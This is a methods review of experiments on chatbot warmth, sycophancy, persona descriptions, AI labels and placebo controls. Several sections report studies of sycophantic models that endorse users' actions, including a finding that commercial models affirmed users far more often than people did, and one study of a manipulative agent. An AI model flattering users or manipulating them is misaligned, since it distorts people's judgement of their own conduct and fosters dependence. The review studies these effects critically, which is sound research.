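The results by type of user are weaker. Among people whose first message asked for information or ideas, the relational persona seemed to increase the number of files in the first session by 18.7%. That is about 0.08 files per person, and the spread of the data implies a standard error of about 0.06, so the increase could easily be due to chance. Among people who began with a specific task, the researchers found no significant effects in the first session.

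The control persona also had a strong character. It was prompted to be authoritative and stoical, to use as few words as possible, and not to mirror an upset user's emotions. No group used the model without a persona, so the difference could have arisen because users liked the relational persona or because they disliked the control persona.

The relational prompt also told the model to ask users how they felt about the progress of the conversation. Replies to these questions would count as further exchanges even if users didn't enjoy the conversation more. The control persona gave the answer first, so users may have needed fewer exchanges to get what they wanted. These differences could explain why exchanges per session rose by about 15%. They are less likely to explain the rise in the number of sessions, because a new session began only when a user returned after at least 30 minutes.

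A live platform lets researchers observe people who have their own reasons for using a chatbot and can leave whenever they like. Researchers measure what users do rather than how they answer a questionnaire. But the logs do not record whether users felt lonelier or happier, and researchers cannot control how much people use the chatbot. Users averaged 1.7 sessions in 18 days, compared with 20 sessions in the steering trial.

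The persona's effect on sessions grew from 3.4% in the first six days to 25.4% and 30.4% in the next two six-day periods, though this growth was significant only at the 10% level. More frequent use may not mean that the persona benefits customers. In the steering trials, people became more attached to warm chatbots without any detectable improvement in their health.

### Flattery compared with condemnation

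The steering vector made the model more sycophantic as well as warmer, so it helps to know what flattery does on its own. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines this in three experiments on personal conflicts, with 2,405 people in total.

In two of the experiments, participants imagined themselves in a dispute that someone had described on Reddit, where the consensus was that the writer had behaved badly. They then read a reply that either took the writer's side or agreed with the consensus. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a version of GPT-4o for eight rounds. All participants rated how right they had been and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

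| Experiment | Effect of flattery on feeling in the right (scale 1 to 7) | Effect on willingness to repair (scale 1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, two writing styles | +2.07 | −1.34 |
| Imagined dispute, two supposed sources | +1.55 | −1.04 |
| Live conversation about a real conflict | +1.03 | −0.49 |

The size of the live effect depends heavily on how the researchers instructed the comparison model. An earlier version of the paper, with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), gives the instructions for both models. The researchers told the flattering model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the comparison model to treat them as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable". The effect of 1.03 points is therefore the difference between approving and condemning the user's actions.

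A neutral model might have produced ratings between the two or outside that range. If its users had ended up halfway, flattery would account for about half a point. Participants rated themselves only after the conversation, so we can't tell from the data whether the flattering model made people more self-righteous, the condemning model made them more doubtful, or both.

The flattering model was realistic, endorsing users' actions about as often as leading commercial models did in 2025, when Cheng and colleagues found that 11 models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The condemning model was much less like a real product, so although the live experiment shows that a chatbot's stance can influence how people judge their own conflicts, it doesn't show how much their judgement would change if developers made chatbots more balanced.

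The claim that sycophancy distorts judgement has stronger support from the experiments with imagined disputes than from the live experiment, because the imagined disputes have a better control. Their critical reply followed the arguments of people who had read the story. In the live experiment, nobody had independently judged the conflicts. Some participants had probably behaved well, and a model that condemned them was as misleading as one that flattered someone who had behaved badly.

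The same problem affects the finding that people prefer flattery. After the live conversation, users of the flattering model were more willing to use it again, by 0.61 points on a 7-point scale, and trusted it more. They may have liked the flattery, or users of the other model may have disliked being told they had acted immorally. A tactful model that mentioned both sides might have been just as popular.

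### Warm wording with the same message

In one of the experiments with imagined disputes, Cheng and colleagues also separated tone from agreement by having GPT-4o rewrite each flattering and each critical reply to sound like a close friend without changing the content. This comes closer to varying warmth alone than steering does, because the warm replies did not agree with people any more than the neutral ones.

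The friendly tone had no significant effect on how right people felt or how willing they were to repair the relationship. It did seem to raise trust in the morality of the critical reply, though not the flattering one, by 0.41 points on a 0-to-7 scale. A warm manner may therefore make criticism easier to accept. However, a single written reply about someone else's dispute is only a brief exposure to warmth, and a month of conversation could have effects that this experiment couldn't detect.

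### Do different controls explain different results?

None of the main comparisons in these studies used an ordinary model as the control:

| Study | Warm or flattering version | What it was compared with | Was there a default model? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steering trials | Seeks a relationship | A version that avoids one | Yes, but not in the main comparison |
| Li and colleagues | Empathetic, asks about feelings | A terse and stoical persona | No |
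| Cheng and colleagues, live experiment | Approves of the user's actions | A version that condemns them | No |

In all of these studies, people preferred the warmer or more approving version, or used it more. This is much weaker evidence that they would prefer that version to an ordinary chatbot, because each comparison version had features that could put people off.

Warmth increased attachment in the steering trials but did not change people's moral judgements in the experiment with rewritten replies. The results may differ because attachment and moral judgement are different outcomes. They may also differ because the rewriting kept the amount of agreement constant and the steering did not, so some of the attachment may have come from the AI agreeing more often.

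The choice of control may also help explain why the revised analysis of the MIT and OpenAI trial found no significant effect of an engaging voice on emotional dependence. That trial compared the engaging voice with a neutral voice and with text, which is probably a smaller contrast than between a chatbot that seeks a relationship and one that avoids it. The steering trial also had about twice as many participants, so it could detect smaller effects.

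A trial could separate warmth from agreement with four chatbots: warm and agreeable, warm and candid, neutral and agreeable, and neutral and candid. A fifth group would use the default model, to show whether each version raised or lowered attachment relative to it. If warmth increased attachment equally in the agreeable and candid versions, its effect would be independent of agreement. If warmth increased attachment only in the agreeable versions, the effect would require both traits, and a company could make its chatbot warm but candid with less risk of fostering dependence.

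## How can what people are told about an AI be separated from what it does?

The chatbots in that proposed trial differ only in how they behave. But a company that makes its chatbot warmer will usually advertise it as warm too, so customers get the new behavior and the new description together. If they feel more attached to it, either change could be the cause. Researchers studying alcohol had a similar problem, because drinkers usually know they are drinking alcohol.

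### The balanced placebo design

In the early 1970s, most experts thought that alcoholics lost control of their drinking because of an automatic physical reaction to alcohol, as Miller (1995) recalls in *Loss of Control Drinking In Alcoholics*. Marlatt, Demming and Reid tested this in 1973 by varying the drink and its description separately. They gave some participants vodka and tonic and others only tonic. They told half of each group that the drink contained alcohol and the other half that it did not. Alcoholics and social drinkers both drank more when they believed they were drinking alcohol, whether or not the drink contained any.

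This arrangement is called the balanced placebo design. Researchers have also used it with caffeine, nicotine and marijuana, according to *Novel study designs to investigate the placebo response*. To apply it to a chatbot, they would randomly assign people to a warm or a neutral version, and independently to a description of it as warm or neutral. Suppose people then rate how cared for they feel, from 0 to 100:

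| | Called neutral | Called warm | Effect of the description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral chatbot | 50 | 58 | 8 |
| Warm chatbot | 55 | 70 | 15 |
| Effect of the behaviour | 5 | 12 | 7 (interaction) |

Warm behaviour adds 5 points when people expect a neutral chatbot and 12 when they expect a warm one. The difference between these effects is the interaction:

(70 − 58) − (55 − 50) = 12 − 5 = 7

A company that compared its old chatbot, described as neutral, with its new one, described as warm, would find a difference of 20 points. Of these, 5 come from the behaviour alone, 8 from the description alone, and 7 appear only when the two occur together, so it would be wrong to credit all 20 to the warm replies.

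Researchers can remove the confusion with only two groups by describing both chatbots in the same words. But that gives them only one column of the table, so they would find an effect of 5 or 12 points depending on the words they chose. They need all four groups to learn how much the description changes the effect. If the standard deviation is 20 points, an 80% chance of detecting this interaction requires about 256 people per group, compared with about 44 per group for the average effect of the behaviour.

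Many experiments use only one row of the table. In the "half" version of the design, everyone gets a placebo and the researchers tell half of them that it is the drug. Kosch, Welsch and colleagues (2022), in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction*, call this a placebo study and reserve "placebo-controlled study" for a comparison between a sham and a working system. In the example, a placebo study would compare the neutral chatbot under its two descriptions, which gives a difference of 8 points. A placebo-controlled study would compare the two chatbots when both are called warm, which gives a difference of 12.

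The false descriptions have to be believable. In *Empirically based comparisons of the reliability and validity of common quantification approaches*, researchers poured water from a vodka bottle into fruit juice while participants watched. Out of sight, they had misted the drinks with alcohol and floated 2 ml of it on top. They left out one of the four possible groups, people who would drink alcohol but be told it was juice. Their moderately impairing dose would have been hard to hide. Describing a warm chatbot as neutral has a similar weakness, because its first sympathetic reply contradicts the description.

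### One chatbot, three descriptions

In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI*, Pataranutaporn, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave people one of three descriptions of a mental health chatbot: that it had no motives, that it cared about their well-being, or that it was manipulative. The 310 participants talked to it for about half an hour to decide whether they would recommend it to a friend. Within each group, about half used a chatbot based on the language model GPT-3 and the others the rule-based ELIZA.

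| Average trust (1 to 7) | Told it had no motives | Told it was manipulative | Told it was caring |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.59 | 3.81 | 5.13 |
| ELIZA | 1.88 | 2.02 | 1.83 |
| Difference | 2.71 | 1.79 | 3.30 |

With GPT-3, people who expected a caring chatbot trusted it 1.32 points more than people who expected a manipulative one. They also rated it higher on empathy (5.24 vs. 3.88) and on its mental health advice (4.52 vs. 3.58). With ELIZA, none of these ratings differed significantly between descriptions of the chatbot. Which chatbot people used affected their trust more than what they had heard about it.

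The researchers concluded that descriptions have more influence when the chatbot is more sophisticated. A significant effect for one chatbot and a non-significant effect for the other do not establish this, because the two effects could still be similar. A direct test using the published averages shows that replacing the manipulative description with the caring one raised trust by 1.51 points more for GPT-3 than for ELIZA (standard error about 0.4), which is unlikely to be chance. When "caring" replaced "no motives", the difference between the chatbots was only 0.59 points, which could easily be chance.

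Even the clearer interaction may partly reflect the limits of the rating scale. ELIZA's trust ratings were close to the minimum of 1, so a bad description could hardly lower them. A good description could have raised them but did not, which suggests that people stop relying on a description once a chatbot has clearly performed badly.

The warning about manipulation was false, since the chatbot was the same for everyone. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) describes an experiment in which the agent really was manipulative and an interface pointed out its tactics to some participants during the conversation. Those participants changed their beliefs less and had less faith in the agent's good intentions, while their view of its competence changed less. A description can therefore alter how much a system influences people as well as how they rate it. But an accurate running commentary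 also gives people information about each message, so its effect is not comparable to the effect of a single sentence beforehand.

### Sham AI assistance

The effect of a description can also be tested without a working AI. Kosch and colleagues asked people to solve word puzzles, supposedly with the help of an AI that adjusted the difficulty, but the puzzles were not adjusted for anyone.

In the first experiment, some participants were told that the system responded to their errors, and others that it analysed their heart rate and facial expressions through a webcam. A third group expected no adaptation. The analysis included 255 of the 369 recruits. The rest were excluded, mainly for failing questions about the instructions. Participants who expected the system to adapt to their errors predicted better performance than those who expected no adaptation, and also rated their performance higher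 afterwards. The webcam story had no significant effect on either rating. All three groups solved between 68% and 71% of the puzzles.

In the second experiment, the researchers recruited 100 people and analysed data from 75 of them, each of whom did 40 puzzles with the sham webcam system and 40 without it.

| | With sham AI | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Puzzles people expected to solve | 24.4 | 21.1 |
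| Puzzles they solved | 61.2% | 60.8% |

After using the AI, people still believed it had helped, although they had become less optimistic about both conditions. A company that asks users whether a new assistant improved their work could therefore get a favourable answer even if the assistant does nothing. Measuring actual performance is safer, though the sham may have had a real effect on it in either direction. The published statistics imply a 95% interval from about 5 percentage points worse with the sham to 6 points better.

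People who expected more from the sham also tended to gain more from it (r = 0.28). Expecting a benefit may improve performance, but expectations were not randomly assigned. Someone who felt alert before the sham condition might have predicted a good result and then achieved it.

Kloft, Welsch and colleagues (2023), in *AI enhances our performance, I have no doubt this one will do*, tried to make people pessimistic instead. They attached electrodes to 66 participants, who had to identify letters flashed on a screen, and told them an AI would adjust the pace of the task to their stress levels. One group heard the system was reliable and had improved earlier users' performance. The other heard it was risky and had made users worse and more stressed. Everyone did the task both with the imaginary AI supposedly active and with it supposedly inactive.

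The negative description made no clear difference to how much people expected the AI to help. Averaged over both descriptions and over ratings from before and after the task, people thought they would get 142 of 200 letters right with the AI and 130 without it. The analysis of an online follow-up included 90 people, all of whom read the negative description. About half had to answer questions about it correctly before continuing. This half still expected to be faster and to do slightly better overall with the AI, but they did not expect to give more correct answers.

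A researcher who wants a control group with low expectations therefore can't assume that a discouraging description of the AI will produce one. Expectations in the laboratory did change depending on whether participants were told the AI was on or off.

Kloft and colleagues also report that the sham improved performance, but the evidence is weak. People responded in 604 milliseconds on average with the AI "active" and 611 with it "inactive". That gap is 0.12 standard deviations of each person's difference between the two conditions, and with only 58 people in the analysis, it could easily be due to chance. The effect looked more certain in the researchers' model because the model used more than 22,000 single responses and assumed that the sham affected everyone equally.

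### Who wrote it and who is said to have written it

Experiments on written replies can test all four combinations of actual and stated author, because researchers can put either label on a finished text. *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?* (Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall, 2025) used 65 medical questions from an online forum, each with one reply by a physician and one by ChatGPT. Each participant imagined being the patient, read one reply with its author labelled correctly or incorrectly, and rated its empathy from 1 to 5.

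| | Called a chatbot's reply | Called a physician's reply | Effect of the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written by a physician | 2.33 | 2.58 | 0.25 |
| Written by the chatbot | 3.30 | 3.65 | 0.35 |
| Effect of authorship | 0.97 | 1.07 | 0.10 (interaction) |

Comparing the two authors under the same label isolates the effect of the text, including its length, structure and tone, and comparing the two labels on the same text isolates the effect of what people believe about its source. Here the interaction was close to zero, so the two effects added up. When replies were labelled truthfully, the chatbot scored 0.72 points higher (3.30 against 2.58). This comparison shows what patients would experience if clinics disclosed the use of AI, but it mixes both effects, because the labels reduced a larger advantage that came from the text.

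Yin, Jia and Wakslak (2024), in *AI can help people feel heard*, used the same design with people's own problems. Participants described a difficult situation and later received a reply from either another participant or Microsoft's Bing Chat. The researchers matched the typical length of the human and AI replies. They told each person either that a human wrote the reply or that Bing Chat did, regardless of its true source, and 456 people rated how heard the reply made them feel.

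In one experiment, AI-written replies made people feel more heard, but labelling replies as AI-written made them feel less heard. A reanalysis of the data in cjleelab's *실험 & 통계 분석 실습*, a Korean course page on statistics, implies effects of roughly d = 0.44 for authorship and d = 0.52 for the label, with practically no interaction. The two effects nearly cancel when the labels are true, which fits the report in *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* that correctly labelled human and AI replies made people feel equally heard.

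An ordinary comparison of human and AI support would have shown no difference and missed both effects. By the same calculation, the label had a larger effect on how connected people felt to the responder (about d = 0.6) than on how accurate they thought the reply was (about d = 0.25).

Truthfully labelled AI replies did better than human ones in the experiment by Ruben and colleagues but only matched them in the one by Yin and colleagues. Differences between the human replies probably explain part of this. In the Ruben experiment, the human replies came from physicians answering strangers on a forum in their own time, and raters who did not know who had written each reply found the physicians' replies much more hurried than the chatbot's (d = 1.82). Yin and colleagues had instructed their human writers to make the recipient feel understood. Neither experiment measures how AI compares with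 humans in general.

*Comparing the Value of Perceived Human versus AI-Generated Empathy* (Rubin, Perry and colleagues, 2025) reports nine studies, with 6,282 people, that tested the effect of the label alone. AI wrote all the replies, and the researchers told participants that they came from either a human or an AI. People found the same replies more empathic, supportive and authentic when they thought a human had written them. The effect held across different language models, reply lengths and response delays, and came mainly from replies that emphasised shared feelings and care. These studies measure the effect of the label more thoroughly than a single four-group experiment could, but they cannot show how human-written replies would have compared.

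The label may matter less for arguments than for empathy. *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026) found that AI-written political messages shifted people's views by 9.74 points on a 100-point scale. Messages labelled as AI-written were 1.04 points less persuasive than messages labelled as human-written, with a 95% interval from 2.89 points less to 0.80 more. The label could therefore have removed up to about 30% of the effect, but not most of it. One possible reason for the difference is that readers can judge an argument from the text, whereas a statement such as "I feel for you" is true only if the writer has feelings.

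### Explanations that explain nothing

An explanation can persuade people because of the information in it or merely because it sounds like a reason. In an experiment by the psychologist Ellen Langer and colleagues, someone asked to go first at a library's copying machine. When the request was small, 60% agreed if the person gave no reason, and 94% agreed if the person claimed to be in a rush. But 93% agreed when the reason was "because I have to make copies", which is true of anyone using a copying machine. A reason like this, which adds no information, is called a placebic explanation.

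Eiband, Buschek and colleagues (2019), in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, adapted this idea to a mock-up of a nutrition app. Thirty people used it to plan meals for an imaginary mother. One group got no explanations. A second got placebic explanations, such as a statement that the app needed personal details "because they are necessary for the algorithm". The third learned that the app used those details to calculate calorie needs and nutritional values, and saw the app's confidence in each recommendation.

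| | No explanation | Placebic | Real |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who trusted the algorithm and its recommendations | 2 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| People who chose the recommended salad | 0 of 10 | 4 of 10 | 4 of 10 |

The placebic explanation is a sham in the same sense as a sham chatbot. Comparing real explanations with placebic ones estimates the effect of the information, while comparing placebic explanations with none estimates the effect of everything else about being given a reason. A study that compared real explanations only with no explanation would combine the two effects. Eiband and colleagues therefore recommend using both a placebic baseline and one without explanations.

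The results are only suggestive. With ten people per group, the difference in salad choices could be due to chance, and the study could have missed a real advantage of informative explanations. One of the placebic explanations also promised an outcome, so it was not quite empty. It told people that they would "reach the best result" with the recommended meal because the algorithm had calculated it, and participants who chose the salad said they wanted the best possible result for the mother. A stricter control would have made the same promise to all three groups and varied only the reason.

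A poor explanation can also make people less likely to follow an AI. In *My, my, how can I resist you?*, Spillner, Ringe and colleagues asked people to decide whether songs had won or lost in the Eurovision Song Contest, with the help of an AI's predictions. Fewer people followed the AI when it came with bogus explanations than when it came with none. The bogus explanations were meant to sound plausible without reflecting how the AI had reached its prediction. They gave people more to disagree with than an empty reason would, because people could compare the content with their own impression of the song.

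Researchers could use the same control for chatbots that give reasons for their advice. If a chatbot suggests a walk and explains that the user mentioned sleeping badly after days indoors, the placebic version might suggest a walk "because it could be a good thing to do". Both versions would need the same advice, confidence and length.

### When a description changes the conversation

In a live conversation, the label can affect what the chatbot writes, which it could not do in the experiments on written replies. Someone who expects a caring chatbot may confide more and write in a friendlier way, and a language model will usually respond in kind. The chatbot then behaves differently in the two groups, even though the software is the same.

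MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?* describes such a feedback loop in the experiment with three descriptions, but the detailed results support only part of it. When people came to see the GPT-3 chatbot as manipulative, both their messages and its replies became more negative over the conversation, according to two automatic measures of tone. When people came to see it as caring, their messages did not become more positive, and its replies became significantly more positive on only one of the two measures. ELIZA's replies showed no significant trend.

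These comparisons also group people by what they concluded about the chatbot, which the researchers did not randomly assign. The belief that the chatbot was manipulative may have resulted from an unpleasant conversation rather than caused it. Comparing the tone of conversations across the three assigned descriptions would avoid this problem.

Whether the feedback matters depends on the experiment's purpose. A company choosing how to advertise a chatbot wants to know the whole effect of the description, including any change in how customers write. A psychologist studying how beliefs colour perception has to keep the replies the same. Researchers can do both by running the live experiment first and then showing its transcripts to new readers, with the descriptions reassigned at random. Suppose that calling the neutral chatbot warm raised ratings by 8 points in live use. If new readers who all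 saw the same description rated the transcripts from the "warm" group 3 points higher, the conversations had probably changed. The 3 points would only roughly indicate how much that change contributed to the live effect, since reading someone else's conversation differs from having one.

### Disbelief and unintended meanings

People may not believe what they are told about an AI. According to MIT News, 88% of people who were told that the chatbot was caring believed it, but only 44% of those who were told that it was manipulative did. In the experiment by Kloft and colleagues, 27 of 64 people fully believed that an AI was adjusting the task. Disbelief usually makes the effect of a description look smaller than it would be if everyone believed it.

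Comparing only the people who believed the description breaks the random assignment. Among users of the GPT-3 chatbot, those who thought it was caring trusted it 2.79 points more than those who thought it was manipulative, over twice the 1.32-point difference between the groups assigned those descriptions. Some of the larger gap probably comes from people who disliked their conversation and therefore thought badly of the chatbot.

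Excluding people who fail to recall the label can bias results in much the same way as uneven dropout. Ruben and colleagues recruited 2,484 people but kept only the 1,454 who passed several checks, including one on who had supposedly written the reply. Of those kept, 978 had seen the physician label and 476 the chatbot label. If the groups started out equal in size, about 79% of the physician group remained but only 38% of the chatbot group. Some of the label's apparent effect could therefore come from differences in who remained. Researchers can reduce this risk by also reporting results for everyone they assigned, and by testing beforehand whether people notice and believe each label.

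Leaving out the label does not solve the problem, because people guess who wrote the text. In the experiment with political messages, 39% of those who saw no label thought a human had written the message, 31% thought an AI had, and the rest were unsure. People can also doubt a label they are given. Rubin and colleagues found that people rated replies presented as human as less empathic when they suspected the writer had used AI, though replies that seemed insincere may also have raised that suspicion.

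A label also conveys more than the feature it is meant to vary. "Physician" implies training and responsibility as well as humanity, so the label effect that Ruben and colleagues found is not simply a preference for humans. *The illusion of empathy* found that people judged emotional messages more favourably when they supposedly came from friends than when they supposedly came from strangers or an AI. People also judged AI-generated messages more harshly when they were about a terminal illness than when they were about the birth of a child. The effect of replacing "AI" with "human" may therefore depend on which human the reader imagines and how serious the occasion is.

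Researchers can separate some of these meanings by using more labels. To test whether people value human replies for the effort behind them, an experiment could label the same message as written by a person in one minute, by a person in twenty minutes, or by an AI. If the message did no better with the one-minute label than with the AI label, effort would explain much of the preference. If it did equally well with both human labels, readers would seem to care more that a person had written to them at all.

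## How can researchers check that the conditions differed only as intended?

An instruction to be warm can change several things about a chatbot at once. The warm version might also write longer replies, make more mistakes, agree more often or ask more questions, and people might spend more time with it. If its users then feel less lonely, any of these differences could be the reason.

### Bundled features

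Fong and Grimmer (2023), in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, describe a text as a bundle of features. Researchers measure the feature that interests them, such as whether a campaign advertisement attacks an opponent, but other features, such as information about where to vote, may also affect readers. Researchers can randomly assign people to texts, but they can't randomly assign the feature alone, because they can change it only by changing the words. The comparison isolates the feature's effect only if the unmeasured features have no effect on the outcome or are unrelated to the measured one.

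Fong and Grimmer reviewed 51 articles from two leading political science journals that used texts as treatments. Going by their percentages, another feature of the text could have produced the effect in 29 of the articles, and 47 used only one text per condition. A result from a single text may not apply to others. For example, an attack might work in a humorous advertisement but fail in a solemn one.

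A language model writes new replies for each person, so the experiment includes thousands of texts and their accidental features average out. But this doesn't remove systematic differences between conditions. If a prompt meant to make replies warmer also makes them longer in general, collecting more replies will not remove the difference in length.

A text can also change what people believe about things it does not mention. Dafoe, Zhang and Caughey (2018), in *Information Equivalence in Survey Experiments*, call two descriptions "information equivalent" if they leave people with the same beliefs about the background of a situation. If Z is 1 for one description and 0 for the other, and B is a person's background beliefs, this means:

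B(Z = 1) = B(Z = 0)

To test this condition, Dafoe and colleagues asked 3,080 Americans about an imaginary country that was developing nuclear weapons. In the basic version, they told some people that the country was a democracy and others that it was not. They then asked about ten other characteristics of the country, such as its religion and oil reserves, and the two groups' beliefs differed on all ten. People who read about a democracy were more likely to imagine a rich, mainly Christian ally of the United States, and those beliefs could themselves make people less willing to attack the country.

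Dafoe and colleagues use the term "placebo tests" for questions whose answers should not depend on the description. In a trial of chatbot warmth, researchers could ask people who they think made the chatbot and how recent it is. A warm manner does not change these facts, so different answers between conditions would show that people had inferred more than warmth from the chatbot's manner. Asking whether the chatbot understands its users would be a poor placebo test, because warmth may work by making people feel understood.

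The experiment also compared three remedies. Asking people to think of a general situation rather than a real country did not help. Specifying the country's trade, alliances and military strength reduced the differences on those points and closely related ones, but not on others. The best remedy was a story in which an officer shot at the president of a fragile democracy, and chance decided whether the president survived or died and was succeeded by a military dictatorship. Whether the president survived revealed little about the country's other characteristics, such as its religion, so people had less reason to change their beliefs about them.

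A chatbot trial could do the same by telling everyone that a lottery decides which conversational style they get. People would then have less reason to treat the style as a sign of the developer's skill or motives, but they might also pay more attention to it. A lottery may not fully solve the problem. In another experiment that Dafoe and colleagues describe, about subsidised childcare, a lottery reduced the differences in background beliefs but did not remove them, perhaps because winners assumed that more places were available.

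Differences in background beliefs do not always change the conclusion. In the nuclear weapons study, people were less willing to attack a democracy in every version of the story, and the effect was slightly larger in the version where chance decided the form of government.

### Fixing the content and changing the tone

The most direct way to keep the content the same across conditions is to write it once and change only its tone. Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026) did this in *The Decision to Verify*, where 199 people answered six difficult factual questions with help from a warm or neutral chatbot based on GPT-4.1. The chatbot gave everyone three correct answers and three wrong ones, and participants could check them online.

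The researchers generated neutral answers, then had the warm chatbot rewrite them, so both versions contained the same claims and mistakes. If the researchers had generated the warm answers separately, the warm answers might have contained different facts or sources.

The rewriting still changed more than warmth. Every warm answer began with "Amazing question!" and ended with an offer to explore the subject further. Praise may affect people differently from friendliness, and the additions probably made the answers longer. The researchers also fixed only the first answer to each question in advance. If participants wrote back, the two chatbots generated their replies separately, though many participants never wrote back.

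People rated the warm chatbot as warmer than the neutral one (5.66 vs. 4.78, d ≈ 0.8). The neutral chatbot's rating was fairly high, so the experiment compared a very warm chatbot with a moderately warm one.

When the chatbot was wrong, the odds that a participant agreed with it were about twice as high with the warm version, but the 95% interval was 1.1 to 3.9. Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases agreement with wrong answers. Their estimate for correct answers was almost the same, at 1.9 times, though it narrowly missed statistical significance. Warmth may therefore make people more likely to accept any answer, whether it is right or wrong.

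People can also do the rewriting. In *A Design-based Solution for Causal Inference with Text* (Tierney, Katta and colleagues, 2025), participants wrote political arguments, and others edited them to change how much intellectual humility they expressed while keeping everything else the same. In 6,994 evaluations of 1,830 texts, readers found the humble arguments less aggressive, but also less informative and less persuasive. Anyone can compare an original with its edited version and judge whether the editor changed anything else.

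Researchers need to decide what counts as content before editing begins. Wibisono and Wang (2026) note in *Causal Inference with Unstructured Treatments* that changing one feature of a text can also change its topic and meaning, and have researchers define which part must stay the same. For a warm chatbot, the facts and advice are clearly content, but a question such as "How did that make you feel?" is harder to classify. If warmth in the theory being tested includes showing interest in feelings, removing the question would weaken the treatment, but if warmth means only a friendly tone, both versions should include the question.

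### Measuring the replies

Researchers cannot write every reply in a live conversation in advance, so they have to measure what the model does. They can start by sending the same few hundred user messages to both versions of the chatbot and comparing reply length, the number of questions, factual errors and how often each version agrees with a false statement. This shows how the versions themselves differ. The same measurements on conversations from the trial also reflect users' reactions, since someone who enjoys a conversation may write more and receive longer replies.

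*Role of Personality in Conversational Information Seeking* (Abukar, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) shows why such measurements are necessary. In the study, 26 people used three assistants that ran on the same model but were prompted to be extraverted, conscientious or neutral. The extraverted assistant wrote longer replies, and conversations with the conscientious one had more turns. Someone who preferred one assistant might therefore have liked the length of its replies or the pace of the conversation rather than its personality.

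Before the study, Abukar and colleagues generated sample replies to check that the intended traits were visible. Researchers can also give the model a personality questionnaire under each prompt. This is quick, but a model instructed to be outgoing will probably describe itself as outgoing, whether or not it behaves that way when a user asks about phone prices. The questionnaire can show that the prompt changed the model's self-description, but researchers still have to look at its conversations.

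People who do not know which prompt produced a reply can rate its warmth, competence, clarity and agreement with the user. Ideally, only the warmth ratings would differ between conditions. Raters will notice that some replies are warm, but they do not need to know what the experiment is testing. They may judge a pleasant reply to be clearer or more competent than it is, so researchers should count errors and words directly where they can.

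Participants' own ratings show whether they noticed the intended difference, but may also reflect how useful the chatbot was. If a trial varies a chatbot's memory, as the steering trials did, researchers should also ask participants whether they thought the chatbot remembered them.

### Crossing features

If warm replies tend to be longer, researchers can use a factorial design to vary warmth and length separately. Comparing warm and neutral replies of the same length then separates the effect of warmth from that of length.

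Li, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring the Effects of Chatbot Anthropomorphism and Human Empathy*, used a larger design of this kind with 244 people. The eight versions of their chatbot varied in whether it had a human-like or chatbot identity, expressed more or less emotion, and used non-verbal cues. The chatbot helped people label 20 images, got the last eight wrong and then apologised. Each of the three human-like features made people offer it more emotional support. Comparing only the most and least human-like versions could not have shown that each feature contributed.

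About 122 people saw each form of a feature, enough for an 80% chance of detecting an average effect of roughly d = 0.36. But each of the eight versions had only about 30 users, so the experiment could easily have missed interactions between features.

Li, Zhu and colleagues also concluded that identity and emotional expression worked by increasing people's empathy for the chatbot. The evidence for this is weaker because they did not randomly assign empathy, and people who felt more of it may have been more helpful anyway. Acharya, Blackwell and Sen (2018), in *Analyzing Causal Mechanisms in Survey Experiments*, recommend giving or withholding information about a possible intermediate cause, so that the experiment controls it. For example, if people might like a warm chatbot because they assume it is competent, researchers could show some users of both versions the same record of its accuracy.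 If warmth had a smaller effect among those users, assumptions about competence would probably be part of the explanation.

### Why adjusting afterwards can mislead

Researchers who find an unwanted difference often try to remove it with statistics. For instance, if people spent more time with the warm chatbot, researchers might compare only people who used the two versions for similar amounts of time. But this can undo the random assignment.

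Suppose each chatbot has equal numbers of outgoing, average and reserved users, whose loneliness scores are 40, 50 and 60. Neither chatbot changes loneliness. Outgoing people use either chatbot heavily, reserved people use either one lightly, and average people use theirs heavily only if it is the warm one.

| Average loneliness | Neutral chatbot | Warm chatbot | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavy users | 40 | 45 | +5 |
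| Light users | 55 | 60 | +5 |
| Everyone | 50 | 50 | 0 |

Comparing everyone correctly shows that the warm chatbot has no effect on loneliness. Among heavy users and among light users, it seems to increase loneliness by 5 points, and adjusting for use would give the same wrong answer. The warm chatbot's heavy users include average people, while the neutral chatbot's heavy users are all outgoing, so adjusting for use compares different kinds of people.

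Montgomery, Nyhan and Torres (2018), in *How conditioning on post-treatment variables can ruin your experiment*, found the same problem in real data. They described a state judge to about 1,200 Americans and told a random half that Donald Trump had listed her as a possible Supreme Court nominee. This lowered support for keeping her in office by 0.214 points on a four-point scale. The estimated drop shrank to 0.057 points when they adjusted for how far people thought the judge's politics were from their own. Among people who thought her politics were close to theirs, mentioning Trump appeared to raise support by 0.257 points.

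This happened because mentioning Trump made the judge seem more conservative, so the people who saw her as close to themselves were more conservative than those who saw her that way when Trump wasn't mentioned. Montgomery and colleagues found that 35 of 75 experiments in three leading political science journals had adjusted for, or selected people by, something the treatment could have affected.

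The analysis by Yazan and colleagues has this problem too. They adjust their estimate of warmth's effect for trust in chatbots, which they treat as a general tendency but measured after the experiment. They also adjust for confidence, the perceived difficulty of each question, messages sent and websites visited, all of which warmth could have changed. They also excluded people who agreed with every answer and finished in under five minutes. If warmth made people accept answers without thinking, this rule could have removed some of the people warmth influenced most. An unadjusted comparison of agreement rates among everyone they assigned would avoid these problems.

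Researchers can safely adjust for something measured before assignment, because the chatbot cannot have affected it. Adjusting for features of the replies is easier to defend when researchers prepared the replies in advance, since readers could not influence them. Even then, each condition needs both long and short replies, and other features that vary with length may still distort the result. Asking both models the same questions partly protects the length adjustment by Ibrahim and colleagues. Users help determine how long a live conversation lasts, which is one reason the link between usage time and outcomes in the trial by Fang and colleagues is hard to interpret.

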